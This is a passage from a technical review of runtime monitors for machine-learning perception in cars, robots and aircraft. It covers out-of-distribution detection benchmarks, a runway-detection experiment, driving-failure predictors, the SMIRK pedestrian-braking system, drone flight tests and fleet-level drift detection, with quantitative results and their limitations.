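Suppose one network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and another assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D is 0.53 bits. If both networks had assigned 0.5 to each class because the image was ambiguous, the average would be the same, but D would be 0 because the predictions would not differ. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. Networks that share training data may also make the same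 confident mistake.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer takes n labelled examples that the model did not train on and computes a score of 1 − p for each, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. For a target error rate α, the developer sorts these scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. With 99 examples and α at 10%, q is the 90th score. For each new input, the system outputs every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. A monitor can then reject an image if the set contains more than one class.

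The set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. A distribution shift breaks that condition, so the guarantee fails when a monitor matters most. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the set might contain the correct class 95% of the time by day but only 60% at dusk.

Monitors can also use the fact that real objects do not vanish and reappear. They can raise an alarm if a label flips from one frame to the next or if a detected runway disappears for a single frame. They can also check motion. An object at position x_t moving at velocity v should be near x_t + vΔt after a time Δt, so a detection much further away is suspect. Dario and colleagues note that such checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge of it. The checks cannot catch an error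 that stays the same in every frame. Most benchmarks consist of unrelated still images, so their results provide little evidence of how well these checks work.

### Results on the OpenOOD benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set up a common test for about 40 detection methods, and researchers were still using it in 2026. A detector must separate new images of the training classes from images of other classes. "Near" datasets are harder than "far" ones because they resemble the training images. For ImageNet, where similarity is difficult to define, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. The table gives the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers were two sizes of ResNet, a widely used convolutional network.

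| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method does best on every dataset. ASH leads on ImageNet but is the weakest of these six on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbour leads on CIFAR-10 but is the second weakest on the near ImageNet data, where the most elaborate method improves on the plain softmax probability by only about 0.02. Training the classifier on artificially varied images helped more, and raised ASH's score on that data to 0.822. Zhang and colleagues also found that some detectors, including nearest neighbour, could take orders of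 magnitude longer to run than the simplest scores, which may rule them out for a device that must respond within a fraction of a second.

The ranking also depends on the classifier's design and training. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on a Swin Transformer, a network with a different internal design, ASH had an average AUROC of 0.454 over the five ImageNet datasets, worse than guessing, while the softmax probability reached 0.825. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ResNet that differed mainly in their training. The match between detector and version accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. ASH and ReAct did best, or nearly so, on the version with standard training, which researchers usually use to develop detectors.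 Training methods that made the classifier more accurate than this version tended to make detection slightly worse. A developer who retrains a model to improve its accuracy therefore needs to test the monitor again.

Larger classifiers with more pre-training have raised the scores considerably. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent model. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the best detector for each dataset missed 1.2% of a set of unfamiliar plant photographs, and 16.9% and 33.1% of the two near datasets in OpenOOD. The AUROCs on the near datasets were 0.967 and 0.927, compared with a best average of 0.822 in the 2023 results. These figures are somewhat flattering, because a developer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up cannot choose the best detector for them.

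Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They looked through validation images that an earlier review had not matched to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. More than half showed a close relative of the originally labelled class, such as a different breed or species. On this set, the best detector for EVA02-L missed 65% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its best AUROC was still 0.842, so a respectable AUROC can coexist with a high miss rate at a practical threshold.

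Monitors based on models that match images with words missed fewer unfamiliar objects when they had the objects' correct names. The model compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names, and the monitor rejects the image if the other names fit better. With lists of similar objects generated by a language model, the best system missed 51% of the images of unfamiliar objects. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave it the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects, it missed 6%. The model could already distinguish most of these objects, so the main difficulty was listing them in advance.

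Benchmark scores can also be misleadingly high if a detector was fitted to examples of the unfamiliar data. Researchers usually guard against this by testing on different images from the same unfamiliar dataset. Lee and Kang compared that practice with leaving out the whole dataset. On ImageNet, a linear detector fitted to features had an AUROC of 0.989 under the usual practice, but 0.917 on datasets left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, the score dropped from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple formula that needs no unfamiliar examples. Much of what the detector had learned was how to recognise a particular dataset. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate scores in this way. Field monitors receive inputs from sources that nobody chose, so the relevant scores are those on datasets left out of the fitting.

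Results for everyday photographs may not hold for other kinds of images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed from one image domain to another. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, a classifier of surgical instruments assigned its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from an unfamiliar collection. Detectors based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.337 on that collection, meaning they mostly ranked the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones. This is an extreme case of the problem with classifier confidence that Li and colleagues describe.

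OpenOOD has a stricter version in which familiar objects still count as familiar after their appearance has changed, for instance through blur or a different artistic style. Most detectors' AUROC on the near ImageNet data fell by more than 0.1, because they tended to reject such images. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault, since the objects themselves are the same. It is less clearly a fault for safety, because the standard classifier was right on only 54% of this wider set of familiar images, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. A monitor that rejected the altered images would therefore also have stopped many errors, though AUROC does not measure how many.

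### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors

Guérin and colleagues tested whether monitors that are good at detecting unfamiliar images are also good at detecting errors. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Each dataset was paired with nine unfamiliar ones. Three contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two types of network, this made 54 scenarios.

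One study began by simulating a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Nobody can build such a detector, but it could be simulated because the dataset each image came from was known. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most scenarios, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and attacks.

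A detector that rejects out-of-distribution inputs can discard many correct answers. One network classified 93.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after moderate brightening. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error prevented.

The share of errors caught also depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a model is right on 93.7% of familiar images and always wrong on unfamiliar ones, which belong to new classes. In a benchmark with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of all errors. If only 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 images produce about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, and the same detector catches only 14%. A product that rarely receives unfamiliar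 images is closer to this second case than to the benchmark.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, softmax probability, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct. The ranking changed with the task. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in this way at detecting unfamiliar images, and the benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD scores could therefore pick the wrong one. The researchers set each threshold to the value that worked best on the test data, so a monitor would probably do somewhat worse in the field.

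Later work with larger images has confirmed the main point. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separated a classifier's correct answers from its errors on familiar ImageNet images. The AUROC was 0.848 for softmax probability and 0.632 for nearest neighbour. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.500, no better than guessing. Yet GRAM separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.897, whether or not the classifier was right about the familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues consider this a strength, because GRAM's score reflects unfamiliarity and is not just a sign of misclassification. For a safety monitor it is a serious gap, because GRAM would give no useful warning of errors on familiar images.

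One response, tested in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), is to accept an answer only if the image is familiar enough by one score and the classifier is confident enough by another. The paper measures the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over levels of strictness, and counts every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. On ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside the softmax probability cut this average by 21% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but by 6% when they were similar. These are best-case figures, because the paper uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of strictness.

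Thresholds chosen in advance worked less well on a new kind of unfamiliar image. In another test, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested it with handwritten digits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high when a monitor accepts many correct answers and few wrong ones. With both of the monitor's scores in use, F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 at the best thresholds for the digits. Using two scores still gave a higher F1 than using one under the same conditions, but the poorly chosen thresholds lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

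This evidence weakens the case against OOD detection but does not refute it. When an object belongs to none of the classes a model knows, every answer the model can give is wrong, and measuring how unfamiliar the input is can catch some of these errors that confidence alone would miss. A developer still has to test the complete monitor against the model's errors, on a mix of inputs that resembles real use.

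### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 with their runway detector. Their study shares three authors with the one by Guérin and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. They combined three of the monitors described above in sequence: the rule check on the aircraft's position and attitude, then the check on four image properties, then a box monitor on the model's internal signals. Any of the three could reject an image.

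The model was a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. The researchers counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true rectangles shared at least 70% of the total area they covered.

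Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the safety gain (errors stopped), residual hazard (errors let through) and availability cost (correct answers rejected), each as a share of all images. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of rejected images that the model got wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that stopped an error |
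|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Rules and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Rules and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Image properties and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

For every 1,000 images, the model made 202 errors. Together, the three monitors stopped 97 of these errors and missed 105, and they also rejected 311 correct answers. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain was fairly close to the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain is also about what one would expect if the three monitors caught errors independently.

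Together, the three monitors stopped only slightly more errors than random rejection would have. They rejected 408 images in 1,000 and stopped about 97 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have stopped about 82. The model was wrong on 20% of all images, 22% of those the rule check rejected and 21% of those the image-property check rejected, so these two monitors did little better than chance. The box monitor was nearly twice as good as chance. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors.

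This comparison is partly unfair to the rule check, which is meant to stop the system from operating where its designers never intended. When it rejects a correct answer from outside the permitted approach path, that counts as lost availability, even though the rules require the rejection. Among the images that passed the rule check, about 80% of the total, the other two monitors stopped a third of the remaining errors and rejected 24% of the correct answers. At ten images a second, that would mean roughly two false alarms every second.

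The image-property check also rejected far more images than expected. Limits at the outermost 1% should exclude a few per cent of images like those in the training set, but the check rejected 19% of the test images. The test set contained new runways. It also contained some images from outside the approach path, a kind the researchers had removed from the training set. This suggests that a developer should measure the false alarm rate on new locations rather than infer it from the percentage used to set the limits.

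In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with brightening, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. These alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the rule check could not detect them. The table gives six of the fifteen results for the image-property check on its own.

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
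|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Fog, light | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 40% |
| Fog, heavy | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 95% |
| Noise, light | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 99.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 100% |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 100% |

The residual hazard was zero, to three decimal places, in six of the fifteen cases. In all six, the monitor rejected at least 99.8% of the images. With light noise, the model would have been right on 68% of them. This result shows that the monitor recognised the alteration, but not that it can separate the model's errors from its correct answers, because switching the system off would also have reduced the residual hazard to zero.

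Whether a high rejection rate is acceptable depends on the conditions. The stated ODD excludes fog, so a monitor that rejects nearly every image in heavy fog is enforcing a limit that the rule check could not enforce without weather data. Dario and colleagues also argue that such alterations are rare enough in practice to make a high rejection rate tolerable. The monitor's performance on medium frosted blur is harder to justify. The blur nearly doubled the model's error rate, but the monitor stopped only 16% of the errors while rejecting 22% of the correct answers.

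The box monitor performed worse on most of the altered images. Under severe noise, the model gave wrong answers on 82% of the images, and the monitor rejected only 6% of these but 46% of the few correct ones. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal signals for each runway the model detects, so it has nothing to examine when the model detects none. The researchers conclude that a system should filter out clearly altered images first and leave the rest to the box monitor.

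They conclude that the whole arrangement loses too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems, and they describe this loss as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

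## Trials in simulators, robots and aircraft

In a moving machine, a monitor's alarm has to change what the machine does, for instance by making a car brake or an aircraft abandon a landing. Whether that prevents an accident depends on how early the alarm comes and how the machine responds. A trial in a simulator or a real vehicle can measure both, while a test on a fixed dataset ends once the monitor accepts or rejects an image. However, several of the studies below scored their monitors on recordings, so the alarms never changed the machine's course.

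### The time budget

Detection time runs from when a hazard comes into view until the monitor raises an alarm. Reaction time runs from the alarm until the fallback has made the machine safe. Their sum must be less than the time to harm, which is how long the machine would take to reach the hazard if nothing changed.

For a car that has to stop, the sum is easier in metres. If the car travels at speed v, brakes with deceleration a, and first has the hazard in view at distance d, it stops in time if

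v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

where t is the time until the brakes take hold, including detection. Take a car at 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, with an obstacle 78 metres ahead, which is four seconds away. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 27 metres to stop. That leaves 51 metres, or 2.6 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take hold. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², braking takes 47 metres and only 1.6 seconds are left. An automatic brake that responds in 0.3 seconds fits either budget easily. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and take over fits neither.

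### Choosing the fallback

Stopping is not always the safest response. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* that a car at high speed on a motorway may be unable to reach a safe state immediately, and that a highly automated car cannot rely on a person to take over. So such a car has to keep driving safely for a while after something goes wrong.

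*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) examines a camera system that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. If the system reports a person who is not there, the aircraft can hover and look again, fly to another pad or ask a pilot. The false report becomes dangerous if those options run out, and an attacker could provoke false reports at several pads at once. If the system misses a person, the aircraft lands on an occupied pad.

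A graded fallback can also allow time for a slower monitor. Language models, and vision-language models that take images as well as text, can interpret what a scene means. One might recognise that the Chinese sign outside the restaurant in Lyon is decoration, but this may take seconds. Suppose it takes two seconds on the wet road above. A car that holds its speed while it waits covers 39 metres, then has only 39 metres left when it needs 47 to stop. If a fast check triggers gentle braking at 2 m/s² as soon as it flags the scene as unusual, the car has slowed to 56 km/h by the time the answer arrives and can stop with 13 metres to spare. A false alarm from the fast check then slows the car slightly instead of causing an emergency stop. The arrangement doesn't help if the fast check misses the anomaly or the language model confidently gives the wrong answer.

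### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early attempt to warn of failures seconds ahead in a network that steers a simulated car. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the car is somewhere new. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that a single odd image doesn't raise the alarm.

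The researchers ran 72 simulations with three steering networks on three tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog to most of them. They cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The most sensitive version warned in time of 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions, or about one a minute, and in 12% of the harmless windows in altered conditions. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results do not support that. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in normal conditions to 0.2% of windows, or two to three an hour, but caught only 56% of failures.

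SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when the researchers asked for warnings roughly six seconds in advance. They advise caution about this result because the bad weather on their tracks was designed to build up smoothly, so signs of trouble appeared long before each crash. A child running out from behind a van would give no such early signs.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with newer monitors on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in severe weather or darkness, some in milder weather, and the rest in sunshine with steering networks that the experimenters had deliberately made faulty. The newer monitors included ensembles, which measure how much separately trained networks disagree, and dropout, which runs one network many times with random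 parts switched off. ThirdEye examines which parts of the image influence the steering. The table gives averages over the three groups of failures.

| Monitor | Caught 1 s ahead | Caught 2 s ahead | Caught 3 s ahead | Alarms that were real, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
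| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The first column matters least because a one-second warning leaves almost no time to react. The simulated car drove at a constant 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and would need almost 13 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s². It travels 13.4 metres in one second, so the brakes would have to take hold within 0.04 seconds. A two-second warning leaves about one second to react, and a three-second warning leaves about two. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in this simulator which found that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at that speed. Three seconds ahead, the ensembles of 5 and 50 networks missed about one failure in six, and an ensemble of ten, which did best, missed about one in eight.

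SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, catching 41% of their failures three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of ten caught 87%. This fits the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and model errors, since the weather was familiar and the fault lay in the steering. However, the ensembles consisted of sound networks, not the faulty ones, and scored images from existing simulations. They may have been reacting to the car's unusual position as it drifted towards the edge of the road.

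The ensembles were fast enough to be practical. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles. But each steering network occupied only 4.7 megabytes, and an ensemble of much larger driving models would be harder to fit on a car's computer. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's best threshold from the same results.

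In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into its next action. The steering networks in both studies are policies learned by imitating a human driver, so these monitors are failure detectors for learned robot policies. Driving off the road is a convenient failure to study because it happens at a definite moment. A robot arm might instead keep repeating a failed grasp while every camera image looks normal. A monitor for that arm would have to track progress on the task, for example by raising an alarm when a grasp that usually takes five seconds has taken ten. Such an alarm comes too late to predict the failure, but it may still be early enough to prevent damage.

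### A pedestrian brake that can refuse to brake

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and its monitor's output changes what the simulated car does. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and gives the complete safety argument for its machine-learning component. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small: a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

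The process starts when radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A camera model then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If the model detects a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few rules test whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes all these checks.

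A rejection by this monitor therefore stops the car from braking automatically and leaves braking to the driver. Borg and colleagues chose this design because unnecessary emergency braking can also kill and the driver cannot counteract it, whereas the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. A false alarm from the monitor can leave a pedestrian without automatic braking, so it reduces safety as well as availability.

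In system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, each time on the first frame after the four-second limit. The camera component typically took 22 milliseconds and never more than 52. SMIRK never braked in another 13 scenarios, where the object was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. Two of the pedestrian scenarios still ended in collisions because the person started too close. In one, a car travelling at 11 m/s slowed to 3 m/s before hitting a pedestrian who had been 15 metres away. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and was hit at almost the car's full speed of 16 m/s, although a car that brakes hard for about a second would normally lose much more speed. No monitor could have given the car more time to brake in either case.

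In tests on a separate set of about 158,000 images, the monitor reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Many of the 330 were real children whom the model had outlined inaccurately. In doing so, the monitor also discarded 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, a drawback that was not apparent in the scenarios. The share of images in which the system missed a nearby pedestrian rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the project's limit of 7%.

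The test images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom had appeared in training. Of the 2,762 discarded detections, 2,546 were of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The camera model had detected the worker almost every time, but the monitor discarded many of these detections, perhaps because his clothes were unlike anything in the training images. If the three people appeared equally often at close range, the system missed him in 8 or 9% of the close-range images of him, which is above the limit set for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues did check that limit for children, where the rate was 0.81%.

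Such errors are worse because the monitor is designed to keep rejecting any object it has rejected once, whatever later frames show. If it rejects the road worker when he first appears, the car will not brake for him. SMIRK braked in all four basic scenarios that included him, but a system with this error rate would usually pass all four.

When the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed the total error too little to be detected. The team therefore gave it only the area around each detected object. Even then it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off for anything less than 10 metres away.

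In Aslam and colleagues' monitor, disagreement between sensors calls for a fallback, whereas in SMIRK the car does not brake if the camera fails to confirm what the radar has found. The monitor compares the objects that one model finds in camera images with those that another finds using lidar. It counts only mismatches that exceed set limits and fall within a zone around the car that changes with speed and steering angle, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not raise an alarm. The method needs no statistics about the training data, but it cannot detect an object that both sensors miss. Aslam and colleagues tried it on a model car in a laboratory. Their evaluation was qualitative and used scenarios written in advance, so it can indicate whether the method works but not how often.

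### Flight tests for an air taxi

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested their landing-pad system on a six-rotor drone at an airfield in Cochstedt in October 2022. An onboard neural network searched the camera images for people, represented by mannequins. One group of monitors checked whether the drone was within the network's operational design domain (ODD): 20 to 50 metres above the ground, no faster than 10 m/s, and with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The system calculated height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's altitude, measured by satellite navigation.

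Another monitor checked the drone's position against four overlapping permitted areas and a narrow tube around the planned route, and used a timer to check that the drone reached each waypoint on schedule. In one flight, it correctly followed the drone from area to area and registered that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one. A further monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, the same four image properties as in the runway experiment. The system marked the network's output as trustworthy only if all the monitors agreed.

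The drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 people. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images from inside the ODD, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

This is good evidence that the limits on height, speed and camera angle were relevant. But the size of the improvement depends on the flight plan. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one limit, such as by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An air taxi that rarely left its ODD would gain much less from the check.

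The network also missed 13% of the people inside the ODD, and the checks on height, speed and angle cannot catch those errors. Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the pad many times, since the network processes up to 15 images a second. Hovering would do little to help detect someone whose clothing blends into the concrete, because the network would tend to miss that person in frame after frame.

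For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the blur. The edge measure completely separated the taped images from those of the untaped flights inside the ODD, with values of at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. The flight tested only one strong blur, and the runway experiment showed that the same kind of check can miss a milder one.

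Torens and colleagues relate their design to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, updated in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the ODD of each machine-learning component and to monitor whether inputs stay within it, in both range and distribution. The design checks flight conditions to cover the range and compares image properties with the training data to cover the distribution. EASA also wants the system to monitor its outputs and its confidence, to record data that can explain its behaviour afterwards, and to warn the user of unsafe conditions in time to act.

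That last requirement is another time budget. If a drone is climbing at 2 m/s towards a 50-metre limit, a warning at 45 metres gives the pilot 2.5 seconds to react, and a warning at the limit gives none. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the limit. In their design, a light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and the pilot can see how many images it has rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and can look for people in it.

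EASA's guidance also calls for a way to disable the machine-learning component and a backup to take over from it. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component should be allowed to switch back on once conditions return to normal. Allowing this could make the system switch rapidly between the component and its backup near a limit, but forbidding it would mean that one brief excursion past the limit disables the component for the rest of the flight.

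The team did not aim for full compliance with the guidance. The monitors ran during the flights but were not connected to the autopilot, and the team left out the independent hardware that certification would require. The trial therefore measured how the monitors' limits relate to the network's accuracy in real flight, but not whether an alarm would have led to a safe landing.

### Rare events that the experimenter chose

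A simulator can produce a crash on demand without hurting anyone, but the experimenter decides which hazards occur and how often. In SelfOracle's altered recordings, about 1 window in 17 came shortly before a failure, and 28% of the alarms were real. In normal conditions, the same monitor might see only 1 window in 100,000 that preceded a failure, or about one failure in 80 hours of driving. If its detection rate stayed at 77% and its false-alarm rate at 4.6%, about 1 alarm in 6,000 would be real. The percentage of real alarms in the table of driving monitors also depends on how often failures occurred, and those tests had 265 failures in about 70 short simulations.

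The choice of hazards also limits what can be concluded from a high detection rate. SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid, but it was never tested with a mattress, deer or overturned bicycle. Borg and colleagues explain that their simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the system encounters very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. They had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the camera model could tell simple shapes from people at all. Real roads contain more varied objects, including some that no test engineer would think to add.

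The simulated sensors are simplified too. All pedestrians in SMIRK's tests shared one radar signature, and all geometric shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues say that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they ran very similar scenarios in different simulators and got considerably different results.

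## Off-board tests for change across a fleet or user population

A manufacturer that collects logs from a whole fleet can find changes that no single input would reveal. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 1% of images in most cars, but on 3% in cars with lenses from one supplier. A single alarm could come from either group, but 1,000 images from each would produce about 10 alarms in the first group and 30 in the second, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Fleet logs can also reveal slow changes. For example, if ageing lenses lower a classifier's average confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 over a year, the logs can show the decline even though each image still looks normal.

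### Choosing which events to upload

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, which is too many to send and store for every car. Each car therefore uploads only short recordings of events selected by rules called triggers. A trigger may fire on hard braking, on an alarm from the on-board monitor, or when two models give conflicting results, such as when the camera model detects a cyclist and the lidar model does not. It may also fire when the driver takes over, which can mean the driver disagreed with the system. But drivers also take over for other reasons, such as wanting to leave at the next exit, and an inattentive driver may not take over when needed.

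Manufacturers can also run a new model silently beside the old one, a practice often called shadow mode. Both models receive the same images, but only the old one controls the car, and the car uploads the moments when their outputs differ. Suppose the models only detect whether a pedestrian is ahead. Over a million images, the old model makes 100 errors and the new one makes 60, and 40 of these errors are the same. The models then disagree on 80 images: 60 where only the old one is wrong and 20 where only the new one is. By labelling those 80 images, engineers learn that the new model makes 40 fewer errors, but not how many either model makes in total, because the 40 shared errors cause no disagreement. A silent trial also doesn't show what would have happened if the new model had been in control and, for example, had braked a second earlier, because the old model was driving when the recording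 was made.

Triggers produce a biased sample. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the triggers fire on half of those trips and on 1% of the others. A million trips then yield 500 uploads with an error and 9,990 without, so errors appear in almost 5% of uploads, nearly 50 times their true rate. If engineers know the chance that each kind of trip is uploaded, they can correct for this by dividing each count by that chance, but they can't recover a kind of error that never fires a trigger. A software update that makes a trigger more sensitive will also increase uploads, even if nothing has changed on the road.

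A random sample of trips avoids these problems but contains few errors, about one per 1,000 trips in this example. Fleet operators therefore need triggers to find errors and a random sample to measure how common they are.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of such tests on images. The best overall reduced each image to the outputs of an existing classifier. It works as follows:

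1. Take a reference sample of familiar images that the classifier did not train on, and a recent sample from use.
2. Run both samples through the classifier and record the softmax probability of every class.
3. For each class, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of probabilities. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
4. Divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of classes, and raise an alarm if chance would produce any of the gaps less often than that.

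With ten classes and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5% overall, the test for each class is allowed a rate of 0.5%. Suppose the probability of "pedestrian" is below 0.2 in 60% of the reference images and 75% of the recent ones, and this gap of 0.15 is the largest at any threshold. With 1,000 images in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.08 about 0.5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 images in each sample, the limit is about 0.24, so the same gap doesn't raise an alarm.

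Rabanser and colleagues simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes. The test detected 19% of them from 10 recent images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images. The researchers suggest that detectors for single inputs may be better suited to changes that affect so few images.

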